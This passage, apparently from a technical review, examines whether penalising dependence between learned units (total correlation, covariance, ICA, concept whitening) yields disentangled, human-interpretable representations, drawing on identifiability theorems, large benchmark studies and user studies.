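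Chen and colleagues measured disentanglement with the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, they computed how much information every unit carries about it, subtracted the second-highest value from the highest, and divided by the entropy of the factor. The MIG is the average over factors and equals 1 when each factor has one unit that determines it and no other unit carries information about it. On 2D shapes and synthetic 3D faces, β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG of the methods they compared, and it balanced disentanglement and model fit better than β-VAE as β increased. Removing the penalty on information about the input made no significant difference, which supports the view that total correlation is the important term. But about half of the β-TCVAE runs could still score poorly with the same settings.

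Photographs of celebrities have no complete list of factors, so Chen and colleagues moved one unit at a time and named what changed in the generated face. They found 15 attributes, including baldness, face width and skin colour. One unit changed both a moustache and glasses, and another changed both a smile and a shadow. Those units are polysemantic, even though the training objective penalised dependence between units.

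### Why independence does not identify the factors

A shared unit might be a failure of optimisation, but even perfect optimisation would not solve the problem. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent fair bits, for example whether a shape is large and whether it is on the left. One code uses a unit for each. Another replaces $A$ with $A$ xor $B$, which is 1 exactly when the two bits differ:

| Factors $A$, $B$ | Code ($A$, $B$) | Code ($A$ xor $B$, $B$) |
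|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In both codes all four patterns are equally common, so the total correlation is zero and each code keeps the full 2 bits. But $A$ xor $B$ alone gives no information about $A$ or about $B$, so a person looking only at that unit would learn neither the size of the shape nor its position. No penalty that depends only on the distribution of the code and on how much input information it preserves can distinguish the two codes. The MIG is 1 for the code ($A$, $B$) and 0.5 for the other, but computing it requires knowing $A$ and $B$.

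The number of alternative codes with independent units grows quickly as units are added. Two of Schmidhuber's experiments used 16 equally common inputs and four binary units. There are $16!$, or about 21 trillion, ways to give every input a different pattern, and the units are independent in all of them. If the inputs are themselves four-bit patterns, only 384 of these codes assign one unit to each input bit.

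When the bits are not fair, total correlation can sometimes help identify the correct code. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is on a tenth of the time, the code ($A$ xor $B$, $B$) has a total correlation of 0.21 bits, so the penalty favours ($A$, $B$). But if the factors are fair bits that agree nine times in ten, the correct code has a total correlation of 0.53 bits and the xor code has none. A penalty strong enough to remove all dependence would then select the wrong code. Real factors are often correlated. Chen and colleagues varied how often different combinations of two pose factors appeared in their face images. Disentangled models were still possible, but fewer runs produced one than when all combinations were equally common.

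Continuous units have the same problem. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be independent factors with standard normal distributions, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$U = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad V = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$U$ and $V$ also have variance 1, and their covariance is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the total correlation is again zero, and both units match the prior exactly. Yet $U$ carries half a bit of information about each factor, and changing $U$ changes both factors. A decoder can reverse the rotation before it produces the image, so the data look the same under either code.

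*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many reversible transformations preserve the joint distribution but make every new variable depend on every original one. The paper's construction converts each factor to its percentile and then to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable, rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, and reverses the two conversions. For uniformly distributed factors, such a rotation alone would make the new variables dependent on each other, but the full nonlinear transformation keeps them independent.

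The images alone therefore cannot determine whether a learned code tracks the original factors or the transformed ones, because both generate the same images. Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised learning of disentangled codes is impossible without inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model that favour some solutions over others, and these biases must also fit the data. They describe the result as perhaps unsurprising, since researchers had known since 1999 that assuming independence is not enough to recover sources from an arbitrary nonlinear mixture.

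The theorem leaves open whether existing networks have useful biases, and a VAE's noise gives it one. Suppose that noise in one factor harms reconstruction 25 times as much as noise of the same variance in another, and that the encoder uses standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 for them. Rotating the code by 45 degrees mixes the two factors in both units. An encoder with independent noise in each unit then needs a standard deviation of 0.14 in both to keep the reconstruction error the same, which raises the KL penalty by about 1.2 bits per input. The unrotated code therefore has the lower loss. But this advantage disappears when both factors matter equally for reconstruction, and a direction that matters a great deal need not correspond to anything a person would name.

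### A study of 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well such biases work in practice. They trained β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and three related methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All the models had ten latent units and the same architecture. The team evaluated more than 12,000 of them with six disentanglement measures.

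The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average. The method and its penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%, slightly more than the choice of method. A good seed with a poor setting often beat a poor seed with a good setting, and no method was consistently best. Locatello and colleagues chose the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths, but more tuning would not remove the variation between seeds.

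That variation would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, including reconstruction error, the KL penalty and the estimated total correlation of the code. None of them predicted disentanglement reliably. This qualifies a result from Chen and colleagues, who found that lower total correlation was associated with a higher MIG in β-TCVAE. They compared averages over 40 runs at each value of β, which can help to choose β but not to identify which of the 40 networks has readable units.

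Settings also transferred poorly between datasets. When Locatello and colleagues chose a setting for its score on one seed and tried it with another seed on the same dataset and measure, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both the dataset and the measure changed. The people who most need an unsupervised method have no labels for their own data, so they would have to rely on settings chosen on another dataset.

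Most of these penalties act on sampled codes, which include the encoder's noise, but researchers usually take the mean code as the representation. Locatello and colleagues also used the mean code for their disentanglement scores. They fitted a Gaussian to each version of the code and computed its total correlation. As the penalty became stronger, the total correlation generally fell for the sampled codes but rose for the mean codes. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises covariance between the means.

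Noise can produce this pattern by hiding dependence. Both cases below use invented numbers for two units whose activations each have variance 1. In the first, most of the variance comes from the means. In the second, most of it comes from noise, but the means are much more strongly correlated.

| Variance due to the means | Correlation of the means | Total correlation, mean codes | Correlation of the samples | Total correlation, sampled codes |
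|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.07 bits | 0.27 | 0.05 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.74 bits | 0.16 | 0.02 bits |

A penalty on the sampled code would be lower in the second case, even though its means are far more redundant. Anyone who plans to read the mean activations should therefore measure or penalise the dependence between them directly.

The study also tested whether disentanglement reduces the number of labelled examples that later classifiers need, as researchers often expect. For each model, Locatello and colleagues divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 examples by the accuracy of one trained on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test whether people found the codes easier to interpret.

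### Weak supervision and quantised units

The theorem rules out a method that relies on independence alone, so the usual remedy is to supply more information or stronger assumptions. Some supervision was present from the start, since Higgins and colleagues suggested choosing β with weakly labelled data or by inspecting the generated images. Both require someone who already has an idea of the factors.

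Locatello and colleagues recommend making such supervision explicit. They point to groups of data with something in common, sequences such as video, and settings in which a system can interact with what it observes. The two fair bits show why groups can help. Suppose that training includes pairs of inputs that differ in exactly one factor, without saying which. In the code ($A$, $B$), exactly one unit changes within each pair. In the code ($A$ xor $B$, $B$), both units change whenever $B$ does. A penalty on the number of units that change would therefore select ($A$, $B$), up to the order of the units and which value counts as 1. This doesn't require naming the factors, but it does require knowing that only one of them changed. Neighbouring video frames may come close to meeting this condition, although camera movement or a change in lighting can alter several factors together.

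*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) combines a FactorVAE-style penalty on total correlation with quantised units, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Quantisation can discourage units from mixing factors. Suppose two factors each take the values −1, 0 and 1. A code with one unit per factor needs three values per unit. After a 45-degree rotation, the units represent the sum and the difference of the factors, and each needs five values. Units limited to three values cannot store the rotated code without losing information.

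However, quantisation does not rule out the xor code, whose units are just as binary as those of the code ($A$, $B$). Tripod, which Hsu and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore combines quantisation with a penalty on dependence between units and a limit on how far one unit can alter the effect of another on the output. If size and position affect an image separately, the code ($A$, $B$) satisfies this last condition. The xor code violates it, because changing its first unit makes the shape larger or smaller depending on the second. The condition is an assumption about the data, and it fails when factors interact in the image, for instance when moving one object hides another.

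## Whether people understand independent codes better

The disentanglement scores in the previous section compare units with a list of factors, so nobody has to look at the units to compute them. Kim and Mnih considered asking people to judge images in which one unit changes at a time, but thought this too slow and subjective for comparing algorithms. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) knew of no earlier work that compared disentanglement scores with human understanding, and designed a task to make that comparison in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*.

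### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Participants saw a starting image and a target image, both produced by the same decoder. They had one slider for each continuous unit of the latent code and a set of buttons for any discrete unit. Moving a slider immediately redrew the starting image, and the screen showed how closely it matched the target. Participants solved a question by reaching a 90% match, or 75% for handwritten digits, and could move on if they hadn't solved it after 30 to 45 seconds. Someone who knows what each slider does can set them one after another instead of trying different positions to raise the percentage.

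Two of the datasets, dSprites (which Kim and Mnih call 2D Shapes) and Sinelines, each had five known factors. Each Sinelines curve is the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each dataset, 15 people recruited online used three models with five units each: an ordinary autoencoder with no penalty, a VAE, and a "ground-truth" model whose units are the factors themselves.

Ross and colleagues compared the human results with the MIG and the DCI disentanglement score. The DCI score measures how much each unit matters for predicting each factor. A unit scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all.

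| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, ground truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

Within each dataset, both scores rank the three models in the same order as the share of questions solved, but the sizes of the differences match less well. On dSprites, the VAE's MIG is barely above the autoencoder's, yet participants solved more than three times as many questions with the VAE. The VAEs for dSprites and Sinelines have the same DCI score, but participants found the first nearly as hard as the autoencoder and the second about as easy as the ground truth. *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021)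 also reports high disentanglement scores for models whose units did not look disentangled on inspection.

Comments from a pilot with three users suggest why the VAEs differed. In the dSprites VAE, two sliders moved the shape diagonally, and one user found this confusing. The diagonal movement resembles the 45-degree rotation in the previous section. *Where and What?* (2021) deliberately rotated a disentangled code and found that single units no longer controlled single properties. The Sinelines VAE instead had separate sliders for the line's slope and height.

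The VAE adds both noise and the fixed-prior penalty to the autoencoder, so comparing the two does not isolate the penalty's effect. The evidence that they differ is also weaker than it appears in the table. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests and therefore required a p-value below 0.00011. By this standard, participants solved significantly more questions with the ground-truth models than with the autoencoders, but the difference between the VAEs and the autoencoders was not significant (p = 0.0009 on dSprites and 0.002 on Sinelines). The best-supported result is that people can use units that match the factors, though they still left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved.

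Results also depend on the task. In a second task, other participants looked at static example images and guessed whether a hidden unit had a low, medium or high value. On Sinelines, participants in one version of this task answered correctly 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the ground truth. Users in the pilot said they had matched images by eye without working out what the unit meant. Some real factors are also hard to judge this way, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that has hardly rotated.

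### Handwritten digits

Ross and colleagues tested a total-correlation penalty only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It has no complete list of factors, so they could not compute disentanglement scores there. Each of 105 participants worked with one model, 15 people per model. The study included InfoGAN, an image generator that rewards information between units of the code and the generated image, and a β-TCVAE with an extra unit that received the digit's label during training. These are the results for models with five continuous units, not counting the added label unit:

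| Model | Reconstruction error | Questions solved | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 15.5 | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 16.2 | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | not applicable | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE, β = 10 | 25.4 | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 20.8 | 73% | 3.4 |

The VAE and the β-TCVAE have the same architecture and differ in the weight on total correlation, so comparing them is the most direct test of the penalty. Participants solved 22 percentage points more questions with the β-TCVAE, but its reconstruction error was 57% higher. A t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.05 before correcting for multiple tests. Ross and colleagues also appear to have used one trained network per method, and disentanglement varies so much between random seeds that the difference may come from the seeds rather than the methods.

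The loss of detail may itself have made the task easier. The target images came from the model, so when a model produces a narrower range of images, the targets are more similar and random slider movements are more likely to succeed. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but doubt that it explains their results, because participants did better with the labelled model than with the plain β-TCVAE, even though the labelled model reconstructs images more accurately. This comparison shows that other things matter too, but the loss of detail could still explain the gap between the VAE and the β-TCVAE.

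Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one of seven questions, partly because some had not noticed the buttons. This rule kept 88% of participants for the ten-unit labelled model but only 42% for the ten-unit autoencoder. It removed many of the people who could not use the harder models, so it probably made the differences between models look smaller than they are.

Ten students also tried the autoencoder and both versions of the β-TCVAE while thinking aloud. Eight found the plain β-TCVAE more comprehensible than the autoencoder, and nine found it less comprehensible than the version with digit labels. They described one unit of the plain β-TCVAE as "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0", which suggests that the unit mixed the digit's style with its identity. In the labelled version, one unit received five descriptions that all referred to rotation or skew. Every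 student said that being able to choose the digit helped. These results fit the theorem that independence alone cannot identify the factors, since the labels supplied one factor directly.

The sliders are practical only for small codes. When the labelled model grew from five to ten units, the students' average rating of how well they understood the units fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. In the ten-unit β-TCVAE, they marked three units as "nothing" or "ignore", as one would expect if the penalty had left surplus units unused. *GANSlider* (2022), a study of sliders for image generators, used at most ten sliders because pretests showed that ten were clearly challenging. A hidden layer may have hundreds of units, and a classifier has no decoder to show what changing one of them does.

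The percentage on the screen is another weakness, because eight of the ten students said that it did not match how similar the images looked. *LatentGandr* (2026) describes the same problem in a later slider study, where some reconstructions looked closer to the target despite a larger measured distance. *GANSlider* omitted the distance display because users can solve the task by watching the number alone.

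### Disentanglement in recommendation models

Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, using real data but no human participants. Their four datasets cover CDs (Amazon), films (MovieLens), businesses (Yelp) and children's books (GoodReads). Their five main models turn a user's history into a latent code. PureSVD does this by matrix factorisation, MultiDAE is an autoencoder trained on corrupted input, and MultiVAE is a VAE. The other two, β-VAE and MacridVAE, are explicitly designed for disentanglement.

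These datasets have no known factors, so Dervishaj and colleagues constructed them from item categories. A user had a factor if at least half of the items in that user's history belonged to the category. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each factor from the code and recorded the importance $F_{ij}$ of unit $i$ for factor $j$. With $K$ factors, disentanglement is

$$D = \sum_i \alpha_i\left(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}\right), \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{F_{ij}}{\sum_{k} F_{ik}}$$

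where $\alpha_i$ is unit $i$'s share of the total importance.

To measure interpretability, they used LIME and SHAP to estimate how much each input contributed to the same classifiers' predictions. This gave each factor a profile of the units its classifier relied on. The interpretability score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of profiles. The divergence is 0 when two profiles are identical and 1 bit when they have no units in common.

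Disentanglement and interpretability correlated strongly, with coefficients between 0.51 and 0.95 across the datasets and models. However, the two scores are closely related by construction. If there are two factors, both scores use the same importance values, and each factor's values sum to 1, the two formulas give the same number. For the code ($A$ xor $B$, $B$) in the previous section, a classifier for $B$ needs only the second unit and a classifier for $A$ needs both. If the classifier for $A$ gives the two units equal importance, both scores are 0.31. The scores could diverge in the study, because the importance values came from different methods and there were more factors, but the correlation is still weak evidence about whether a person would understand the units.

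Dervishaj and colleagues measured effectiveness by how well each model ranked items the user had chosen and by how many different items it recommended. They found no consistent correlation between disentanglement and effectiveness. Some correlations were statistically significant when they analysed each dataset separately, but none were when they analysed each model separately. They conclude that their results do not support the supposed trade-off between disentanglement and performance.

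That conclusion concerns disentanglement, and the effect of a penalty is a separate question. A repeated-measures correlation removes the average difference between groups. When the groups are models within one dataset, or datasets for one model, what remains is variation between runs of the same model on the same dataset. The correlation therefore does not compare penalised models with unpenalised ones. The averages for MultiVAE and β-VAE come closer to such a comparison, because β-VAE uses the same kind of output with β set above 1:

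| Dataset | Disentanglement, MultiVAE → β-VAE | SHAP interpretability | Ranking quality (NDCG, top 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | 0.214 → 0.130 | 0.538 → 0.428 | 0.085 → 0.057 |
| MovieLens | 0.186 → 0.131 | 0.469 → 0.411 | 0.385 → 0.355 |
| Yelp | 0.219 → 0.188 | 0.571 → 0.547 | 0.057 → 0.046 |
| GoodReads | 0.138 → 0.105 | 0.497 → 0.465 | 0.343 → 0.300 |

All three measures were lower for β-VAE on every dataset, and ranking quality was 8% to 33% lower. Dervishaj and colleagues tuned each model separately, including the number of units, so the models differed in more than β. Some of the gaps are also small relative to the variation between seeds. Even so, the larger penalty did not visibly improve disentanglement or interpretability. PureSVD, which has no information penalty, had the highest disentanglement on two of the four datasets.

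### Independent axes for word embeddings

Another test changes the axes of a code after training. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to word embeddings, which represented each word as a list of 512 numbers. ICA makes the dimensions uncorrelated with equal variance, then rotates them to make each one as far from Gaussian as possible. Since a Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given variance, this tends to lower the sum of the dimensions' individual entropies, and with it the total correlation.

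Three annotators saw the four words with the most extreme values on one axis, plus an intruder word from another axis, and had to pick the intruder. They succeeded in 42% of cases for the ICA axes and 31% for the original ones, compared with 20% for guessing. All three picked the correct intruder in 190 of about 1,024 cases with ICA and in 90 without it. Since ICA is a linear transformation, Musil and Mareček expect no change in performance on later tasks.

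This is direct evidence that people can find more independent axes easier to read, but independence may not be the cause. Musil and Mareček found that most words lie near zero on a typical ICA axis, while a small group lies far from it, and this sparsity may make the axis easier to name. Removing correlation alone does not seem to be enough. When GPT-3.5 took the same kind of test, it found 467 intruders for ICA, 292 for the original axes and 274 for principal components, which are also uncorrelated. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) used an automatic score and also found more consistent word groups with ICA than with three other linear transformations.

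### Recent studies with people

A search for user studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that compared otherwise identical networks trained with and without an information penalty. Several compared entire methods. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants chose which image region matched a concept learned by a vision model. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ and 60% and 52% with two other methods, but the three methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single training term. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) made a narrower comparison that included a sparse model without the disentanglement mechanism, but participants rated how well each model's description fitted an image, which they could do without understanding any unit.

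Other researchers have used people to check an automatic measure, then used the measure to compare networks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports correlations above 0.74 between its measures and the judgements of more than 218 participants. By those measures, a sparsity loss improved interpretability overall, while dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made concepts clearer but more redundant. *C²R* (2026) tests a consistency penalty for sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using a few active units out of many. Three annotators predicted when 30 of these units would be active, and their predictions matched the language model used as a judge 97.3% of the time. Such checks make large comparisons practical, but the automatic measures are still proxies for human understanding.

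*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) compares pairs of sparse autoencoders that share a random seed and differ only in the regulariser. It scores their units automatically, but the same design would suit a human test. If participants judged units from such pairs across several seeds, without knowing which network each unit came from, the result would reflect the regulariser's effect much more directly than a comparison of different models.

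## Reducing dependence between the hidden units of a classifier

Researchers have also penalised dependence between the hidden units of ordinary classifiers. Most of them wanted to reduce overfitting, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

### Covariance penalties

In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) proposed a penalty called DeCov. For each batch, it takes the matrix $C$ of covariances between the units of a layer and adds up the squares of the entries off the diagonal:

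$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert C\rVert_F^2 - \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C)\rVert_2^2\right) = \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}^2$$

Because the diagonal is subtracted, DeCov does not penalise the variance of individual units. The two binary units that agree nine times in ten have a covariance of 0.2, so their penalty is 0.04. If both activations shrink by half, the penalty falls to 0.0025, but the correlation remains 0.8 and the mutual information 0.53 bits. Training can therefore lower DeCov without making the units less redundant. Cogswell and colleagues note that setting all the layer's weights to zero minimises DeCov, and they checked whether smaller weights could explain their results. An ordinary penalty on weight size barely changed accuracy, so smaller weights probably do not explain the benefit.

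They compared DeCov with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10, training accuracy | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | CIFAR-100, training accuracy | CIFAR-100, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.00% | 75.24% | 99.77% | 38.52% |
| Dropout | 99.10% | 77.45% | 87.35% | 43.55% |
| DeCov | 88.78% | 79.72% | 77.92% | 40.34% |
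| Both | 87.78% | 79.75% | 72.53% | 45.10% |

DeCov reduced overfitting on both datasets and raised test accuracy, though dropout raised it more on CIFAR-100. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, DeCov raised the accuracy of one architecture only slightly, from 58.67% to 58.85%.

Removing dependence should help when the dependence is an accident of the training data, as in another experiment by Cogswell and colleagues. They trained a network to read two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit below five always appeared with a right digit of five or more, but the test images had no such pattern. DeCov raised test accuracy on the right digit from 96.75% to 97.99%, compared with 97.39% for dropout. Cogswell and colleagues also printed the first-layer weights of a digit autoencoder as pictures and observed that DeCov and dropout led to different patterns, but they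 did not score the readability of those patterns or of any unit.

### Zero correlation is weaker than independence

Covariance captures only linear dependence. Suppose that one unit signals the direction of an edge in an image patch and another signals whether there is an edge at all, and that the three kinds of patch are equally common:

| Patch | Direction unit $U$ | Edge unit $V$ |
|---|---|---|
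| Dark to light | −1 | 1 |
| No edge | 0 | 0 |
| Light to dark | 1 | 1 |

The covariance of $U$ and $V$ is zero because the averages of $U$ and $UV$ are both 0. But $V = U^2$, so $U$ determines $V$, and their mutual information is the entire entropy of $V$, 0.92 bits. The DeCov penalty for this pair is therefore zero, whereas an exact penalty on mutual information would be positive.

### Mutual information between neurons

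Xie and Hou (2021), in *MMIM*, a two-page student abstract, use mutual information instead of covariance. They start from an upper bound on a network's error on new data and train the last hidden layer to reduce it. For units $h_1,\dots,h_m$ and label $Y$, the main part of their objective is

$$C_1 = TC(h_1,\dots,h_m) - TC(h_1,\dots,h_m\mid Y) - \sum_i I(Y;h_i)$$

*Information-theoretic regularisation for interpretable neural networks* calls the first term multivariate mutual information, but defines it the same way as total correlation. The second term is the average total correlation within a class. After minimising $C_1$, the method freezes the earlier layers and minimises the mutual information between the output weights and the training activations. It estimates the values with MINE, a neural estimator.

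The terms in $C_1$ mostly cancel. Writing each one as a sum of entropies gives

$$TC(h_1,\dots,h_m) - TC(h_1,\dots,h_m\mid Y) = \sum_i I(Y;h_i) - I(Y;h_1,\dots,h_m)$$

and therefore $C_1 = -I(Y;h_1,\dots,h_m)$. If computed exactly, $C_1$ only rewards the layer as a whole for information about the label. Adding a copy of an existing unit leaves it unchanged, so it does not penalise dependence at all. Separate MINE estimates need not cancel, so real training may behave differently, but then the effect depends on estimation error.

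Xie and Hou also tried each term of $C_1$ separately. Their test used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

| Term added to the loss | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.15% | 90.89% |
| Total correlation | 90.10% | 91.85% |
| Minus total correlation within classes | 89.64% | 91.30% |
| Minus each unit's information about the label | 89.37% | 91.06% |
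| Full method | 90.82% | 92.39% |

Penalising total correlation raised accuracy by about one point, and rewarding it within classes also raised accuracy, by about half a point. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of either gain is due to chance. MINE may also have underestimated the remaining dependence.

Xie and Hou call MMIM "an interpretable regularization method" in the subtitle of the abstract. Here, "interpretable" describes the explanation of why the method works. They compare the units to an ensemble, a group of weak classifiers that performs better when its members learn different things. They measured only accuracy and did not examine what any unit responds to.

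### Penalising only the strongest correlations

Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Decorrelating neurons using persistence*, suspected that removing every correlation would be harmful, since some redundancy may be useful. Their penalty selects a few strong correlations. It treats units as points, with a distance between units $u$ and $v$ of

$$d(u,v) = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(u,v)|$$

It then finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total distance. If $D$ is the set of distances in the tree, the two versions of the penalty are

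$$T_1 = -\sum_{y\in D} y, \qquad T_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}(D) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sd}(D)$$

Minimising $T_1$ lengthens the links, which weakens the correlations they represent. Minimising $T_2$ also makes the links more equal in length. For example, suppose units A, B and C have correlations of 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.6 between A and C. The distances are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The tree contains the first two links, so $T_1 = -0.3$ and $T_2 = -0.05$, and neither version directly penalises the correlation between A and C. In a network with 1,000 units, the tree contains 999 of the 499,500 possible pairs. A pair can include units from different layers. Computing so many correlations is slow, so for larger networks Ballester and colleagues used only the most active 0.5% of units in each hidden layer, plus all the output units.

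They trained 11 networks, three on handwritten digits and eight on CIFAR-10. On the CIFAR-10 networks, test accuracy averaged 67.9% without a penalty, 68.2% with a penalty on the average of all correlations, 69.2% with $T_1$ and 69.5% with $T_2$. Across all 11 networks, $T_1$ and $T_2$ both did significantly better than no penalty. $T_2$ also did significantly better than the penalty on the average of all correlations (p = 0.036), but $T_1$ did not (p = 0.159).

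The baselines were weak, however. Two of the three digit networks reached only 50% and 64% accuracy without a penalty, whereas Cogswell and colleagues' unregularised network read the left digit of each pair with 98% accuracy. A penalty that helps a poorly trained network may do less for a good one. The abstract of *Decorrelating neurons using persistence* in the NeurIPS proceedings calls the experiments "proof-of-concept". Like Xie and Hou, Ballester and colleagues measured accuracy, not interpretability.

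### Whether decorrelated units match more concepts

None of these results indicate whether a person could name more of the units. The rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose that a layer's units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so that their covariance matrix is the identity matrix $I$. Rotating the layer with a matrix $Q$ changes the covariance matrix to

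$$Q\,I\,Q^{\mathsf T} = I$$

The rotated units are also uncorrelated with equal variance, so any penalty based on covariance or correlation has the same value for both layers. This is true even though one layer may have a unit for each concept and the other only units that mix concepts. As with rotated latent codes, the penalty does not determine the axes.

Bau and colleagues tested an earlier claim that single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Rotating AlexNet's layer removed 80% of the matched concepts, which would not have happened if the claim were true. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of matched concepts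 fell in both.

They also checked that the network could learn from rotated units. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with rotated ones. So the task loss barely favours readable axes once the lower layers are fixed, and a correlation penalty doesn't favour them at all if the units have equal variance. Something else in ordinary training, perhaps the activation function, must favour readable axes.

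The original layer was not decorrelated, so the experiment does not test a decorrelation penalty directly. Bau and colleagues' results on batch normalisation are slightly closer to such a test. Batch normalisation rescales each unit to a standard mean and variance over the batch. Adding it to every convolutional layer of an AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but considerably reduced the number of concepts that matched a unit. Bau and colleagues suggest that it "whitens" the activations and so makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. Whitening normally means making units uncorrelated as well as giving them equal variance, and batch normalisation does only the second. They offer this explanation as an intuition and did not test it separately.

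Dropout provides weak evidence in the other direction. It lowered the covariance between units in Cogswell and colleagues' networks, and when Bau and colleagues removed dropout, they found fewer units that detected objects, though more that detected textures. But dropout changes much more than covariance, and removing correlation alone did not help in the word-intruder test. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) nevertheless assumes this link, using decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity in language models.

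### Whitening followed by alignment

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, use the freedom to rotate in order to choose readable axes. Their method replaces a batch-normalisation layer with a layer that computes

$$\hat z = Q^{\mathsf T} W (z - \mu), \qquad W^{\mathsf T} W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $z$ is the vector of activations, $\mu$ its mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix. Multiplying by $W$ whitens the units. The rotation $Q$ then turns the axes to maximise the average activation of example images of concept $j$ on axis $j$. Training updates the rest of the network on the main task and, after every 20 batches, updates $Q$ on the concept images. The method imposes decorrelation exactly instead of encouraging it through a weighted loss term, and it requires labelled examples of each concept.

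Chen, Bei and Rudin started from networks already trained to classify scenes, inserted the new layer, and trained for one more pass through the data. The concepts were objects such as "airplane", "bed" and "person", which they cropped from a separate set of labelled photographs.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy with concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
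| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The changes are all below one percentage point, though the comparison slightly favours concept whitening because the original networks did not receive the extra training.

The interpretability results come from two measures that depend on different parts of the method. The first is the similarity between activations for different concepts, divided by the similarity between activations for the same concept. This ratio averaged 0.94 in a standard ResNet18 and 0.35 with concept whitening. A network without whitening, trained to classify the concepts from its first few units, scored 0.85, so concept labels alone separated the concepts much less well. The measure uses the angles between activation vectors, which rotation does not change, so a randomly rotated whitened layer would get the same score. The ratio therefore cannot show that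 single units are readable.

The second measure does depend on the axes. For each concept, Chen, Bei and Rudin ranked test images by their activation on its axis and computed the probability that an image of the concept ranks above an image of something else. In ResNet18's 16th layer, this probability was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts and eight layers, the aligned axes generally scored higher than both the best single unit of a standard network and the directions that two other methods found after training.

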